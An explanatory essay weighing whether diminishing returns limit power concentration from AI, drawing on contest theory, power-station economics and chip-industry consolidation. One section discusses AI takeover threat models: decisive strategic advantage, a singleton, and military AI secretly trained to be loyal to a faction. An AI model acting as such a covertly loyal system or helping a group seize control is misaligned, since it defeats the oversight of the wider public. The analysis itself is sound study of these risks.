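# Do Diminishing Returns Limit the Concentration of Power from Advanced Technology and AI?

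## What saturation and concentration of power mean

Diminishing returns set in when each additional unit of an input adds less output than the unit before it. Power becomes concentrated when a few actors hold a growing share of economic, military or political control. Many people expect highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) to concentrate power, since only a few companies and states can pay for the most advanced systems. Others expect diminishing returns to keep power dispersed, because leaders stop pulling away and followers catch up when each further unit of computing power, intelligence or force adds less than the last.

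Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) give the clearest version of the reply for AI in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They modelled what developers gain from using more computing power ("compute") to train a system to predict the next fragment of a text, and found that the gains shrink substantially. They argue that even a company that can scale up its models exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage in capabilities. Reaching a conclusion about power takes further argument, and much of the disagreement is about that step.

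### From resources to control

An actor turns resources (money, chips, staff, soldiers) into capability, uses the capability to get results, and through the results gains some control over other people. In a two-candidate election, money pays for a campaign, the campaign wins votes, and the votes win office. The tenth advertisement a voter sees presumably persuades less than the first, so extra money buys less and less persuasion. But a candidate with 50.1 per cent of the vote wins the whole office, so a rich party's last million may win very few votes and still decide who governs.

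Returns can level off at any of these conversions, or at none. *Diminishing returns* means that each addition helps less than the one before but still helps. A student's sixth hour of revision in a day, for example, teaches less than the first but still teaches something. *Saturation* is the point beyond which more input or capability adds almost nothing to the result that matters, like a second fire in a room that is already warm. Returns can keep diminishing forever without reaching that point. The saturation point also depends on the purpose, since a brighter lamp stops helping a reader long before it stops helping a surgeon.

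Whether saturation protects a follower depends on the kind of payoff. An *absolute* payoff depends on how well one performs, regardless of how well others do. For example, everyone who drives well enough in a driving test gets a licence. A *positional* payoff depends on performing better than rivals. When several people apply for a single job, each has to beat the others, even if all of them have become very good.

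*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by trade, copying, theft or independent discovery. It is easily confused with diminishing returns because both help followers, but diffusion does so by improving what followers can do, while diminishing returns slow the leader. Secrecy or law can obstruct diffusion without changing the returns.

*Economies of scale* exist where a producer's average cost per unit falls as the producer grows, and they are exhausted when the average stops falling. A firm can have both economies of scale and diminishing returns, although the terms sound like opposites. Diminishing returns to an input arise when a producer adds more of that input and holds the rest constant. A bakery with one oven gains less from its fifth baker than from its second, because the bakers queue for the oven. Economies of scale apply to the growth of the whole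 business. If the bakery adds ovens as well as bakers, its average cost per loaf can fall, partly because one set of recipes serves them all.

Fixed costs can favor large firms even when spending on design has diminishing returns. If a firm spends $1 million designing a product and $1 making each copy, its average cost is $11 at 100,000 copies, $2 at a million and $1.10 at ten million. Suppose that making the product twice as good requires a design budget ten times as large. A firm with a hundred times as many customers as its rival can pay for the larger budget and still spend only a tenth as much on design per customer as a rival that keeps the original budget. Having more customers to spread the cost over becomes more valuable as improvements become more expensive.

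### What a lead is worth in a contest

Ordinary production combines inputs that help one another. In a conflict, as Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define it, the parties choose costly inputs and set them against one another, so that each side's effort reduces what the other's can achieve. Economists describe such situations with a contest success function, a formula that turns rivals' resources or capabilities into their chances of winning. The commonest version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, is

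p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where *a* and *b* are the two sides' efforts and *p* is the chance that the side with effort *a* wins. (In some applications *p* is a share of the prize instead.) Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, list uses of such formulas in the study of wars, lawsuits, patent races, lobbying, advertising and sport. They also point out that the efforts are often themselves the output of ordinary production: an army's capacity on the battlefield comes out of labour and arms, which other inputs produced in turn. That is the join between the first two conversions, and it allows for quite different returns on either side of it.

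The exponent *m* determines how much a lead in effort improves the chance of winning. Jia and colleagues interpret it as a measure of noise. When *m* is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery and effort hardly matters. As *m* grows without limit, the side with more effort becomes certain to win, like the highest bidder in an auction. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), Hirshleifer showed that when *m* is 1 or below, each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the unit before. When *m* is above 1, returns increase at first and diminish only later. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), Hirshleifer called the exponent's general counterpart the "decisiveness parameter" and treated it as crucial to the outcome of conflicts.

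If capability equals resources raised to the power 0.3, returns to resources diminish steeply. A developer or an army with ten times its rival's resources then has only about twice its rival's capability (10^0.3 ≈ 2). How much that advantage helps depends on the contest.

| Exponent m | Odds in favour of the leader | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
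| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3.3 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

With *m* = 1 the leader wins two times in three, which is a clear advantage but not domination. With *m* = 5 it wins about 97 times in 100, even though the production side is identical. Raising resources to the power 0.3 and then raising the result to the power *m* is the same as raising resources to the power 0.3*m*. When *m* is about 3.3, the two exponents cancel and the odds return to ten to one, the original ratio of resources. Above that value, the contest more than offsets the diminishing returns in production. These exponents are illustrative, but in this formula the odds always depend on their product, so we cannot tell from returns to resources alone how much a resource lead will be worth.

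In a decisive contest, where the exponent *m* is high, the leader has a large advantage at any one moment but is not guaranteed to keep the lead. Hirshleifer's condition for the turning point implies that, with *m* = 5, a follower enjoys increasing returns until it has about 92 per cent of the leader's capability. At half the leader's capability it wins 3 times in 100; at 92 per cent it wins 40 times in 100. The last stretch of catching up is therefore worth a great deal, and a follower with access to funds has a strong reason to attempt it.

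There is a further complication, which concerns growth. Under the power law used above, a tenfold resource lead gives a twofold capability lead whether the two sides are small or enormous. The proportional lead is smaller than the lead in resources, but it does not go on shrinking. The absolute gap even widens. With resources of 10 and 1, capabilities are about 2 and 1. If both sides grow a hundredfold, capabilities are about 7.9 and 4, and a gap of one unit has become a gap of four. Hirshleifer proposed a rival formula in which the chance of winning depends on this difference and not on the ratio:

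p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

where *k* plays roughly the part of *m*. Setting *k* at 1, the leader's chance rises from 73 to 98 per cent as the two sides grow, although their ratio of resources never changes and returns diminish throughout. In the ratio formula with *m* = 1 it stays at two in three. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a uniform battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, where a side that commits nothing can still keep something.

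Only a ceiling on capability brings both the ratio between rivals' capabilities towards 1 and the gap towards zero. Even then, a small lead can matter if the contest is decisive enough. With *m* = 100, a rival with 1 per cent more capability wins 73 times in 100.

A classic mathematical model of combat combines diminishing returns with an all-or-nothing outcome. In Frederick Lanchester's equations of 1916, each army destroys the other at a rate set by its numbers and the quality of its weapons. From these equations, Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, derives a measure of fighting strength equal to the number of weapons multiplied by the square root of their quality. Better weapons therefore bring diminishing returns, and a 21 per cent improvement in quality adds only 10 per cent to strength. But the stronger side is certain to win a fight to the finish, so if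 numbers are equal and there are no reinforcements, that 10 per cent decides the war. The model simplifies real war by leaving out uncertainty and assuming that extra troops do not make easier targets, and Hirshleifer accordingly treated Lanchester's result as the limiting case in which *m* goes to infinity.

### Concentration of power in the AI debate

The worry about AI concerns an extreme case in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. No one today is close to having that much power. *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about 0.6 per cent.

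The holders of such power might be companies, states or small groups inside either. Roughly half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a company with a temporary monopoly on systems that replace labour could gain power by collecting part of that sum. A state could gain it by outgrowing the rest of the world, but according to 80,000 Hours it would have to start with more than half of world output, forgo gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. A small group could gain it because large projects would no longer require many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Those people can object, leak or leave, which AI workers loyal to their owner would not do.

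Companies and states may also gain power at each other's expense. Analysts at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that a near-monopoly at any layer of the AI industry could weaken the American government's power to protect national security if one provider became too big to fail. Power would then shift from a state to a firm, which a comparison of countries alone would not show.

80,000 Hours describes three routes from capability to control, and expects them to reinforce one another. Actors could seize an institution, for instance with military AI systems that obey one official or are secretly trained to be loyal to a faction. They could become rich enough to bypass institutions. Or they could damage other people's ability to understand events and organise against them. A group can seize an institution without having the most force. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president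 of Dahomey (now Benin). They could not have beaten the rest of the army, but such coups succeed when other units fail to intervene. Very little extra capability may therefore be enough where control depends on coordination, though even a large amount may fail against organised opponents.

The same account gives reasons why power might stay distributed. The ceiling on important abilities such as persuasion or AI research may be low. The feedback from using AI to improve AI may be weak. Voters, the press and existing officeholders will defend the power they have, and distrust of AI may limit its use. Only the low ceiling and the weak feedback concern returns. Institutional resistance could succeed even if AI systems became extremely capable, or fail even if they remained modest.

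The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its best-known term, *decisive strategic advantage*, in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarizes it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor that used such an advantage could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency able to solve all the major problems of global coordination. The advantage depends on the gap between the leading project and the next, so the speed of progress matters as much as its eventual level. A project a few months ahead may be far more capable than its rival if capability multiplies in that time, but only slightly more capable if progress is slow.

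*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy example in which the gap between two economies widens without any difference in talent or policy. Both follow the same path of faster-than-exponential growth, but the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at one date and about 150 times as large one unit later. The example assumes accelerating growth, and diminishing returns are one reason to doubt that the acceleration would last.

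Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered Bostrom in a guest section of Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because the inventor earns more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them, and a small group that hoards will do further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. One commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that a project need not outproduce the entire economy if it can overpower some well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. They disagree about the last conversion, from results to control, and measuring the returns to compute would not settle that disagreement.

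Grace added that AI systems could be worth more in total than all of humanity's efforts and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled the copies. This point also applies to arguments on the pessimistic side. For the reasons above, power can also be concentrated even when capability has saturated.

### Three expectations

One expectation is that saturation disperses power. Gundlach and colleagues support the part of this argument about capability, and older theoretical work on conflict also supports dispersal. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when independent rivals can coexist without a higher authority, each dividing its effort between producing and fighting. The arrangement lasts only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly and every rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Where fighting is too decisive,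 the system can give way to hierarchy. This supports the dispersal argument, but it concerns returns to effort spent fighting, while Gundlach and colleagues measure returns to effort spent building capability. If saturation does disperse power, newcomers should reach the technical frontier soon after improvement slows, and the old leaders should lose their control over prices, territory or policy as well as their technical lead.

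A rival view is that saturation is irrelevant because only relative position counts. If the prize goes to the best performer, a shrinking lead still wins it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a related distinction. Poorer developers catch up in the long run on "meek" measures of AI performance, which have a bound, but the owners of compute can entrench their lead where unbounded performance is valuable. If only relative position counts, leads that look trivial in absolute terms should bring large and lasting rewards. It matters that the rewards last, because even a decisive contest spreads its prizes around if the winner changes every year.

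Some expect diminishing returns to concentrate power rather than disperse it, because they raise the cost of staying in front until few can pay it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that the compute for a leading training run cost about $500 million in early 2026, projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, and noted that maintaining the same rate of improvement will require ever-larger investments. According to 80,000 Hours, expense is already the reason so few companies develop such systems. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, describes a further possibility, in which a leader reinvests its gains until a follower can no longer restore the balance.

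Rising costs concentrate an industry only while someone keeps paying for the lead. If customers are content with last year's quality, the leader has spent heavily on an improvement they don't want, and cheaper rivals can survive by serving the rest of the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to bring in revenue, which would slow the growth of training compute for the leaders as well.

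## Electric power stations: when bigger plants stopped being cheaper

The American electricity industry is the strongest historical case for the view that saturation disperses power. For about seventy years, bigger power stations produced cheaper electricity, and the companies that ran them held local monopolies. Around 1970, getting bigger stopped lowering the largest companies' costs. By 2003, firms other than the old utilities controlled more than a third of the country's generating capacity.

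### How falling costs made a monopoly

When Samuel Insull took over the small Chicago Edison Company in 1892, the city had 20 competing electricity suppliers. By 1907 he had consolidated them into a virtual monopoly. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, attribute this to alternating current, which let one station serve distant customers, and steam turbines, which produced power more cheaply the larger they were.

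Part of the saving came from geometry. A pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam, for a much smaller increase in metal. *Electric Utility Generating Equipment* (Gordon, 1990) cites an engineers' rule of thumb that 1 per cent more capacity adds only 0.6 per cent to capital cost. By that rule, doubling a plant's capacity raises its cost by about 52 per cent. If a plant costs $100 million, one company can build a plant twice the size for about $152 million, while two competitors building one $100 million plant each would spend $200 million on the same total capacity.

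A market is a *natural monopoly* when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Local wires are an even clearer example than power stations, since a second company would have to dig up the same streets to reach the same houses. In the early twentieth century, American reformers concluded that competition in such markets was wasteful, and states began to let one company serve each area, supervised by a public commission. Insull had argued for regulation as early as 1898 because he expected it to make borrowing cheaper and to protect the companies from takeover by city governments.

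The commissions had few resources, and the utilities' managers soon controlled much of the process that was supposed to restrain them, according to Hirsh and Sovacool. Customers had little reason to object while prices kept falling. Households paid about 544 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 dollars.

But the utilities did not own the technology behind these savings. As Gordon points out, manufacturers did the research, and utilities chose from the equipment on the market. A newcomer with enough money could buy much the same turbine as an established company, but it had no right to sell electricity to that company's customers.

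### Hotter, larger and less reliable

A steam plant's thermal efficiency is the fraction of the energy in its fuel that it turns into electricity. Thomas Edison's first station, in 1882, had an efficiency of 2.5 per cent. *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves* (Yeh and Rubin, 2007) reports that the efficiency of the best American coal plants rose from 8 per cent in 1900 to 40 per cent in 1960, then stopped improving. In Gordon's figures, the efficiency of the average new plant levels off at about the same time.

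| Measure | Period of growth | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Large generating units, in megawatts (MW) | 5 (1905), 208 (1929), 1,000 (1965) | 1,300 (1972), then a return to smaller units |
| Efficiency of the best new coal plants | 8% (1900), 40% (1960) | 37–38% from the 1980s |
| Average efficiency of new steam plants | 21.7% (1948), 32.6% (1963) | No higher in 1985 |

Physics made the gains from hotter steam shrink. Even a perfect heat engine cannot convert a larger fraction of its heat into work than

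1 − T_cold / T_hot

where *T_hot* is the temperature of the steam and *T_cold* the temperature at which the plant discards its waste heat, both counted from absolute zero. For a plant that discards heat at 27°C, raising the steam from 300°C to 400°C lifts this ceiling from about 48 to 55 per cent. Going from 540°C to 640°C lifts it only from 63 to 67 per cent. Hotter steam also needs stronger and more expensive alloys, so each extra point of efficiency cost more to get.

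The most ambitious plants used "supercritical" boilers, which work at pressures so high that water turns to steam without boiling. Supercritical units made up 63 per cent of new American coal installations from 1970 to 1974, but utilities had essentially abandoned them by the early 1980s because they broke down too often and the repairs and replacement power were expensive. In units larger than about 1,000 MW, turbine blades distorted and furnaces developed faults, so managers went back to smaller models that they trusted. In *Fifteen Years Later*, Hirsh (2013) calls this "technological stasis" and traces it to the behaviour of executives, engineers and manufacturers as well as to the hardware.

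American plants had not reached a final physical limit. In the 1990s, supercritical plants in Japan and several European countries reached efficiencies of 42 to 44 per cent. Yeh and Rubin explain that coal was more expensive there, which justified building more expensive plants, and that operators did not have to burn the high-sulphur American coal that had caused problems in the 1970s. In the United States, larger units stopped improving thermal efficiency at around 250 MW, according to research that Gordon cites, but larger plants still needed fewer workers per unit of capacity.

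Other costs were rising at the same time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) shows that plant construction costs fell until 1970 and then climbed steeply. Pollution rules were one reason. Gordon estimated that the price of generating equipment, adjusted for its performance, rose about 3.5-fold in the decade after 1971–72, or about 2.7-fold excluding the cost of meeting environmental rules. Both figures include general inflation. The fuel crisis of 1973 raised costs further. Saturation ended the steady technical improvement that had let utilities absorb earlier cost increases, though it did not cause the new ones.

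### Measuring the returns to size

Economists can test for a natural monopoly by comparing the costs of large and small companies. Marc Nerlove did so in 1963, using figures for 1955 on output, total cost and the prices of labour, capital and fuel. R Documentation's *Electricity1955* still distributes the data, with 145 usable observations. Nerlove (2022), in *Reminiscences of "Returns to Scale in Electricity Supply"*, recalled that he began with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard form in which a 1 per cent increase in all inputs raises output by the same percentage at every size. It implies a cost function of the form

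ln C = a + (1/r) ln Q + terms for input prices

where *C* is cost, *Q* is output and *r* measures returns to scale. If *r* were 1.25, for example, 10 per cent more output would add only about 8 per cent to cost. But a single value of *r* means that a giant gains as much from growing as a tiny firm does, which rules out saturation by assumption. Nerlove therefore modified the function so that returns could vary with output.

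Christensen and Greene (1976), in *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation*, asked whether the answer had changed by 1970. They compared companies in 1955 with companies in 1970, using a "translog" cost function, which adds squares and products of the logarithms of output and prices. With input prices held constant, it reduces to

ln C = a + b ln Q + c (ln Q)²

and 1 per cent more output adds *b* + 2*c* ln *Q* per cent to cost. While that figure is below 1, average cost falls as a company grows. At 1 the curve is flat, and above 1 average cost rises.

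Christensen and Greene found that in 1955 nearly every company could have cut its average cost significantly by growing. By 1970, companies on the essentially flat part of the average cost curve generated most of the country's electricity. The flat part began at about 19.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly 3,800 MW of capacity. Smaller companies could still cut their average cost by expanding, but merging two large ones would have saved almost nothing in generation. Christensen and Greene concluded that efficient production did not require a few extremely large firms.

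Huettner and Landon (1978), in *Electric Utilities*, doubted the method. It covered only generation, which accounted for about half of total costs, and it counted a holding company's subsidiaries as one firm even when they coordinated little. It also measured size by output, although a utility has to build for the few hours when demand peaks. They instead related costs to peak capacity for 74 utilities in 1971 and found a U-shaped curve, with average production costs higher for the largest companies than for mid-sized ones. Based on their coefficients, the cheapest size for running steam plants was very roughly 1,600 MW. The two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether very large size raised costs or merely failed to lower them, but neither found that the largest companies needed to grow. Bernstein and Parmeter (2019), in *Returns to scale in electricity generation*, applied several estimation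 methods and found that returns to scale had declined between 1955 and 1996.

### What the law had to change

The loss of savings from size did not break up any utility. Hirsh and Sovacool report that non-utility companies controlled only 1.5 per cent of American generating capacity in 1992, two decades after the savings had, according to Christensen and Greene, largely run out. A factory with a cheap generator still had to send its surplus power through the local utility's wires, and the utility could refuse to carry or buy it.

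Congress began to change this with the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. The act required utilities to buy power from certain small producers, at prices based on what the utilities would otherwise have spent to get it. Many of these producers were cogenerators, which used their leftover steam for industrial heat and so used 50 per cent or more of the fuel's energy. Their plants often had capacities below 100 MW. Small plants were also quick to build and tied up less capital, which suited a period when growth in demand had slowed from about 7 per cent a year to 2.4 per cent.

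Congress had wanted to save energy, not create competition. But the independent plants often matched the utilities' costs, which undermined the case for a monopoly in generation. It helped the independents that a kilowatt-hour is the same product whoever makes it, so a plant slightly less efficient than the best could still sell its output whenever its running cost was below the market price.

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 made it easier for independent companies to build plants for the wholesale market, and it let federal regulators order utilities to carry a competitor's power. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission required the utilities under its authority to open their transmission lines to other generators on the same terms they gave themselves. States decided whether to allow competition for retail customers, and 23 had passed laws allowing it by September 2001.

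The new rules left the grid in each area a monopoly, kept its charges regulated, and gave rival generators a right to use it. Economies of scale had run out only in generation. Without that right for rivals, a utility could have used its control of transmission to keep the generating business as well.

Ownership of the power stations also depended on the law. California pressed its utilities to sell most of their fossil-fuel plants. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) lists 4,004 MW of fossil-fuel capacity under Pacific Gas & Electric in July 1998 and 580 MW a year later. Pennsylvania had access to the same turbines but did not require sales, and its utilities kept 82 per cent of the state's generation. Nationally, the non-utility share of capacity reached 34.7 per cent in 2003, but part of the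 increase came from old stations changing owners, so it overstates how much business new plants had won.

### Market power after the break-up

California's new market looked competitive. In July 1999 five independent companies (AES, Reliant, Mirant, Duke and Dynegy) together owned about 70 per cent of the fossil-fuel capacity in the area served by the state's grid operator. None owned more than 17 per cent of that capacity, or more than about 9 per cent of the area's total capacity of about 44,700 MW. If costs levelled off at 3,800 MW, as Christensen and Greene had estimated for 1970, the market had room for about a dozen companies of efficient size. If costs had levelled off only at 40,000 MW, it would have had room for just one, even though costs would have been just as flat beyond that point. The optimistic argument therefore depends on costs levelling off at a size that is small relative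 to the market, a condition its proponents do not always state.

Even a dozen companies were too few to keep prices competitive on a hot afternoon, when demand was close to capacity. Electricity is very costly to store, almost no customers faced prices that changed by the hour, and a station cannot produce much above its capacity. Suppose ten companies can each supply 10 units. When demand is 70, the others can meet it without any one company, so a company that sets its price too high sells nothing. When demand is 95, the other nine can supply only 90, so each company can raise the price even though it has only a tenth of the market.

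Borenstein and colleagues measured how far sellers used this power by estimating what prices would have been under perfect competition. They ranked California's fossil-fuel units by running cost, simulated random breakdowns 100 times for each hour, and took the cost of the last unit needed to meet demand as the competitive price. Actual prices almost exactly matched it in the winter and early spring, when demand was low and rain filled the reservoirs. In June 2000 the average price was $120 per megawatt-hour, against an estimated competitive price of $54. Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59 per cent of the increase to market power, 21 per cent to higher production costs, and the remaining 20 per cent to extra profit that low-cost plants would have earned even under competition.

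In 2000, imports fell by almost half and the in-state plants had to cover the gap, so a single seller could move the price in far more hours than before. The companies themselves had not become larger or more ruthless. Borenstein and colleagues found that, at any given level of demand for the companies' output, the market performed about as it had in the two previous years.

These estimates count every departure from competitive pricing as market power, including those caused by confusion and bad market design. Mansur argues in *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* that the usual method also exaggerates waste because it ignores constraints on how plants operate. For the market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, that method put production costs 13 to 21 per cent above the competitive level, an estimate Mansur considers too high. The objection is weaker for the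 California result. Borenstein and colleagues calculated that start-up costs, which reflect one such constraint, were less than 1 per cent of the market-power payments they had found. Most of the damage in California was also a transfer of money from buyers to sellers rather than wasted fuel.

The former monopolists were among those hurt. A freeze on retail rates stopped Pacific Gas & Electric from charging customers more than about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for generation, while it paid 30 cents or more on the wholesale market, and it declared bankruptcy in April 2001. California began buying power itself and in September ended customers' right to choose a supplier. In 2013, Hirsh still thought that utility managers had lost much of their old influence nationally, although some had regained part of it where states restored regulation. Much of the influence they lost went to federal regulators,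 environmental advocates and the officials who ran public energy funds, as well as to rival producers.

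## Advanced chips: how rising research costs left few manufacturers

Computers once had even stronger economies of scale than power stations. In 1953 the American computer scientist Herb Grosch proposed that a computer's performance rises with the square of its price. Under this rule, known as Grosch's law, a buyer who paid twice as much got four times the speed. Doubling performance therefore added about 41 per cent to the cost, less than the 52 per cent engineers expected for doubling a power station's capacity. Two universities with $1 million each could get twice as much computing by sharing a $2 million machine as by buying separate $1 million machines. Kenneth Knight compared the rental prices of computers from 1951 to 1963 and found that the law held for both commercial and scientific work. The law favoured large central machines and the organisations that could afford them.

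The microprocessor, which fits a computer's whole central processor onto one chip, reversed this after Intel began selling one in 1971. A chip is expensive to design but cheap to copy, so a company that sold millions of processors could offer cheaper computing than one that built a few large machines. Businesses and households bought their own computers and no longer needed time on someone else's. But the economies of scale had moved to the chip factories, where they kept growing.

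### The research behind each doubling

Since the early 1970s the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research this took. They define research productivity as the growth rate of transistor density, about 35 per cent a year, divided by the number of "effective researchers". They calculate that number by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so it includes equipment and materials as well as staff. If research productivity were constant, the same number of effective researchers could keep density doubling every two years forever.

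Using the accounts of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, Bloom and colleagues found that the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor density hardly changed. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by half about every ten years. The factor is 8 if each company's research counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26 if research is defined more broadly. Some of the extra researchers may also have duplicated one another's work, which is likely when several companies are racing to develop the same generation of chips. Halving the growth rate of research effort to correct for this, which Bloom and colleagues consider extreme, would still leave a fourfold rise in effort.

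For competition between manufacturers, proportional growth in transistor density is the useful measure, because customers compare this year's chips with one another, not with older ones. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, raised a fair objection to the word "harder", arguing that steady exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether ideas have become harder to find. At one doubling every two years, density rose about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, so each researcher was adding far more transistors at the end than at the beginning.

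### Who could still build a factory

Factories became more expensive too. The WTO's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?* puts the cost of a leading-edge plant at about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s, a doubling roughly every six years. Zhuo and Tiew's *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing* gives lower figures of under $1 billion until the end of the 1990s, about $5 billion in the 2010s and more than $10 billion in the 2020s. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Report Shows Traditional Competition Metrics Misguided for Semiconductor Industry*, just one of the newest machines for printing circuits can cost more than $400 million. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract manufacturer, routinely spends 40 to 60 per cent of its revenue on research and new plant.

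Meanwhile, most competitors left. *Chip Wars*, an industry newsletter, counts more than 25 leading-edge manufacturers in the 1990s and three in the 2020s. Quartz's *Just four companies will produce the microchips on which the global economy* expected four to remain at the 14-nanometre (nm) generation. (Smaller numbers denote newer generations but no longer match the size of any part of the chip.) GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018. One industry veteran quoted in Communications of the ACM was unworried, saying that two suppliers are enough and three are "great". By September 2024, *Can the world risk a TSMC leading-edge monopoly?* (van Gerven, 2024) considered a single supplier a realistic prospect because Samsung was struggling and Intel was laying off more than 15 per cent of its staff.

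*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) uses two decades of company data to explain why chip manufacturers that fall behind seldom catch up. More than 90 per cent of upgrades move a manufacturer forward by a single generation, so a company three generations behind normally has to work through all three. The price of a generation of chips drops quickly after its launch, but the cost of building capacity for it stays about the same. A late entrant therefore pays about as much for equipment as the leader did but sells its chips for much less. Among the largest contract manufacturers, only TSMC has consistently made an operating profit, while the others' operating profits have often been near zero or negative.

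The same costs that made it almost impossible to enter advanced manufacturing also brought new companies into chip design. TSMC, founded in the 1980s, makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own, so designers such as Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm never had to build a chip factory.

### Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs

Expensive factories only partly explain why so few companies survived, because the chip market was also growing, and a larger market can normally support more firms. In 1991, the economist John Sutton explained why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. His explanation distinguishes two kinds of sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Technology fixes some of them, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory. Others are *endogenous*, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, for example on research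 or advertising.

With technologically fixed costs, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that customers spend *S* in total and *N* identical firms compete for the money by choosing how much to produce. Each gets 1/*N* of sales, and in the standard model its profit margin is also 1/*N*, since more rivals push the price down. Each therefore earns *S*/*N*² before paying its sunk cost *F*. New firms enter until that profit only just covers the cost, which gives the formula that Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take from Sutton:

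N = √(S / F)

A market 100 times as large has room for ten times as many firms.

Now let firms improve their products. Senyuta and Žigić (2012), in *Managing Spillovers*, set this out as a game in three stages: firms decide whether to enter, then how much to spend on quality, then how much to produce. Customers choose whichever product offers the most quality for its price, so a firm that improves its product takes sales from every rival. Reaching quality *u* costs *u*^β in research, where β is greater than 1. If firms cannot copy one another, each one's best research budget is

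R = 2S(N − 1)² / (βN³)

For a given number of firms, each firm's research budget, *R*, grows in proportion to the market. If the market is ten times as large, a better product can gain a firm ten times as many sales, so the firm and its rivals each spend ten times as much on research. Firms stop entering when the profit available to each, *S*/*N*², equals the entry cost plus *R*. Because this profit and research spending grow together, a larger market supports few additional firms.

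In the following example, the entry cost is $0.5 billion and β is 2, so doubling quality takes four times the research. The numbers of firms include fractions because they are exact solutions of the equations.

| Total sales ($ billion) | Firms if only the entry cost matters | Firms if research improves quality | Research per firm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 2.6 | 14.5 |
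| 1,000 | 44.7 | 2.6 | 146 |

In this example, a market 100 times larger has room for ten times as many firms without research, but once firms do research, even an infinitely large market has no room for a third firm. This happens even though research has diminishing returns throughout. A firm in the largest market spends about 100 times as much on research as a firm in the smallest, but its product is only ten times as good.

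In this model, diminishing returns reduce concentration rather than cause it. If β is 4, so that doubling quality takes 16 times the research, the limit on the number of firms rises from 2.6 to 3.7. If β is 10, it rises to 6.9. When research achieves less, firms gain less by outspending their rivals, so they spend less and leave more room for entrants. The reward for having the better product keeps the number of firms small, and chip buyers have paid that reward for fifty years.

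Rising factory prices add to this, but probably could not have cut the number of firms from 25 to 3 on their own. By the square-root formula, that would require the entry cost to rise about 70-fold relative to market size. Factory prices have risen by less than that since the 1990s, and the market has grown.

Sutton's limit on the number of firms can disappear when rivals copy each other's improvements. Senyuta and Žigić extend his model so that rivals get a fraction of each firm's improvements free, and find that when this fraction is above 2/(2 + β), or one half in the example, the number of firms grows with the market. But firms can respond with secrecy, higher pay for key staff or products that are difficult to take apart, and the industry then becomes concentrated again. Very few followers remain in chip manufacturing, which seems to contradict the theory, since Miao estimates that followers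 pay only 22 per cent of what the leader pays for a comparable step in research. Timing probably explains this, because the discount applies to knowledge that the leader has already used, and by the time a follower has learned it, the most profitable years of that generation are over.

Evidence from other industries supports the theory. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found that minimum concentration was higher in markets where firms compete through research or advertising, and that it fell more slowly as those markets grew. Such concentration does not necessarily harm customers. In Ford and Stern's simulation, quality per dollar keeps rising as the market grows, even after the number of firms begins to fall.

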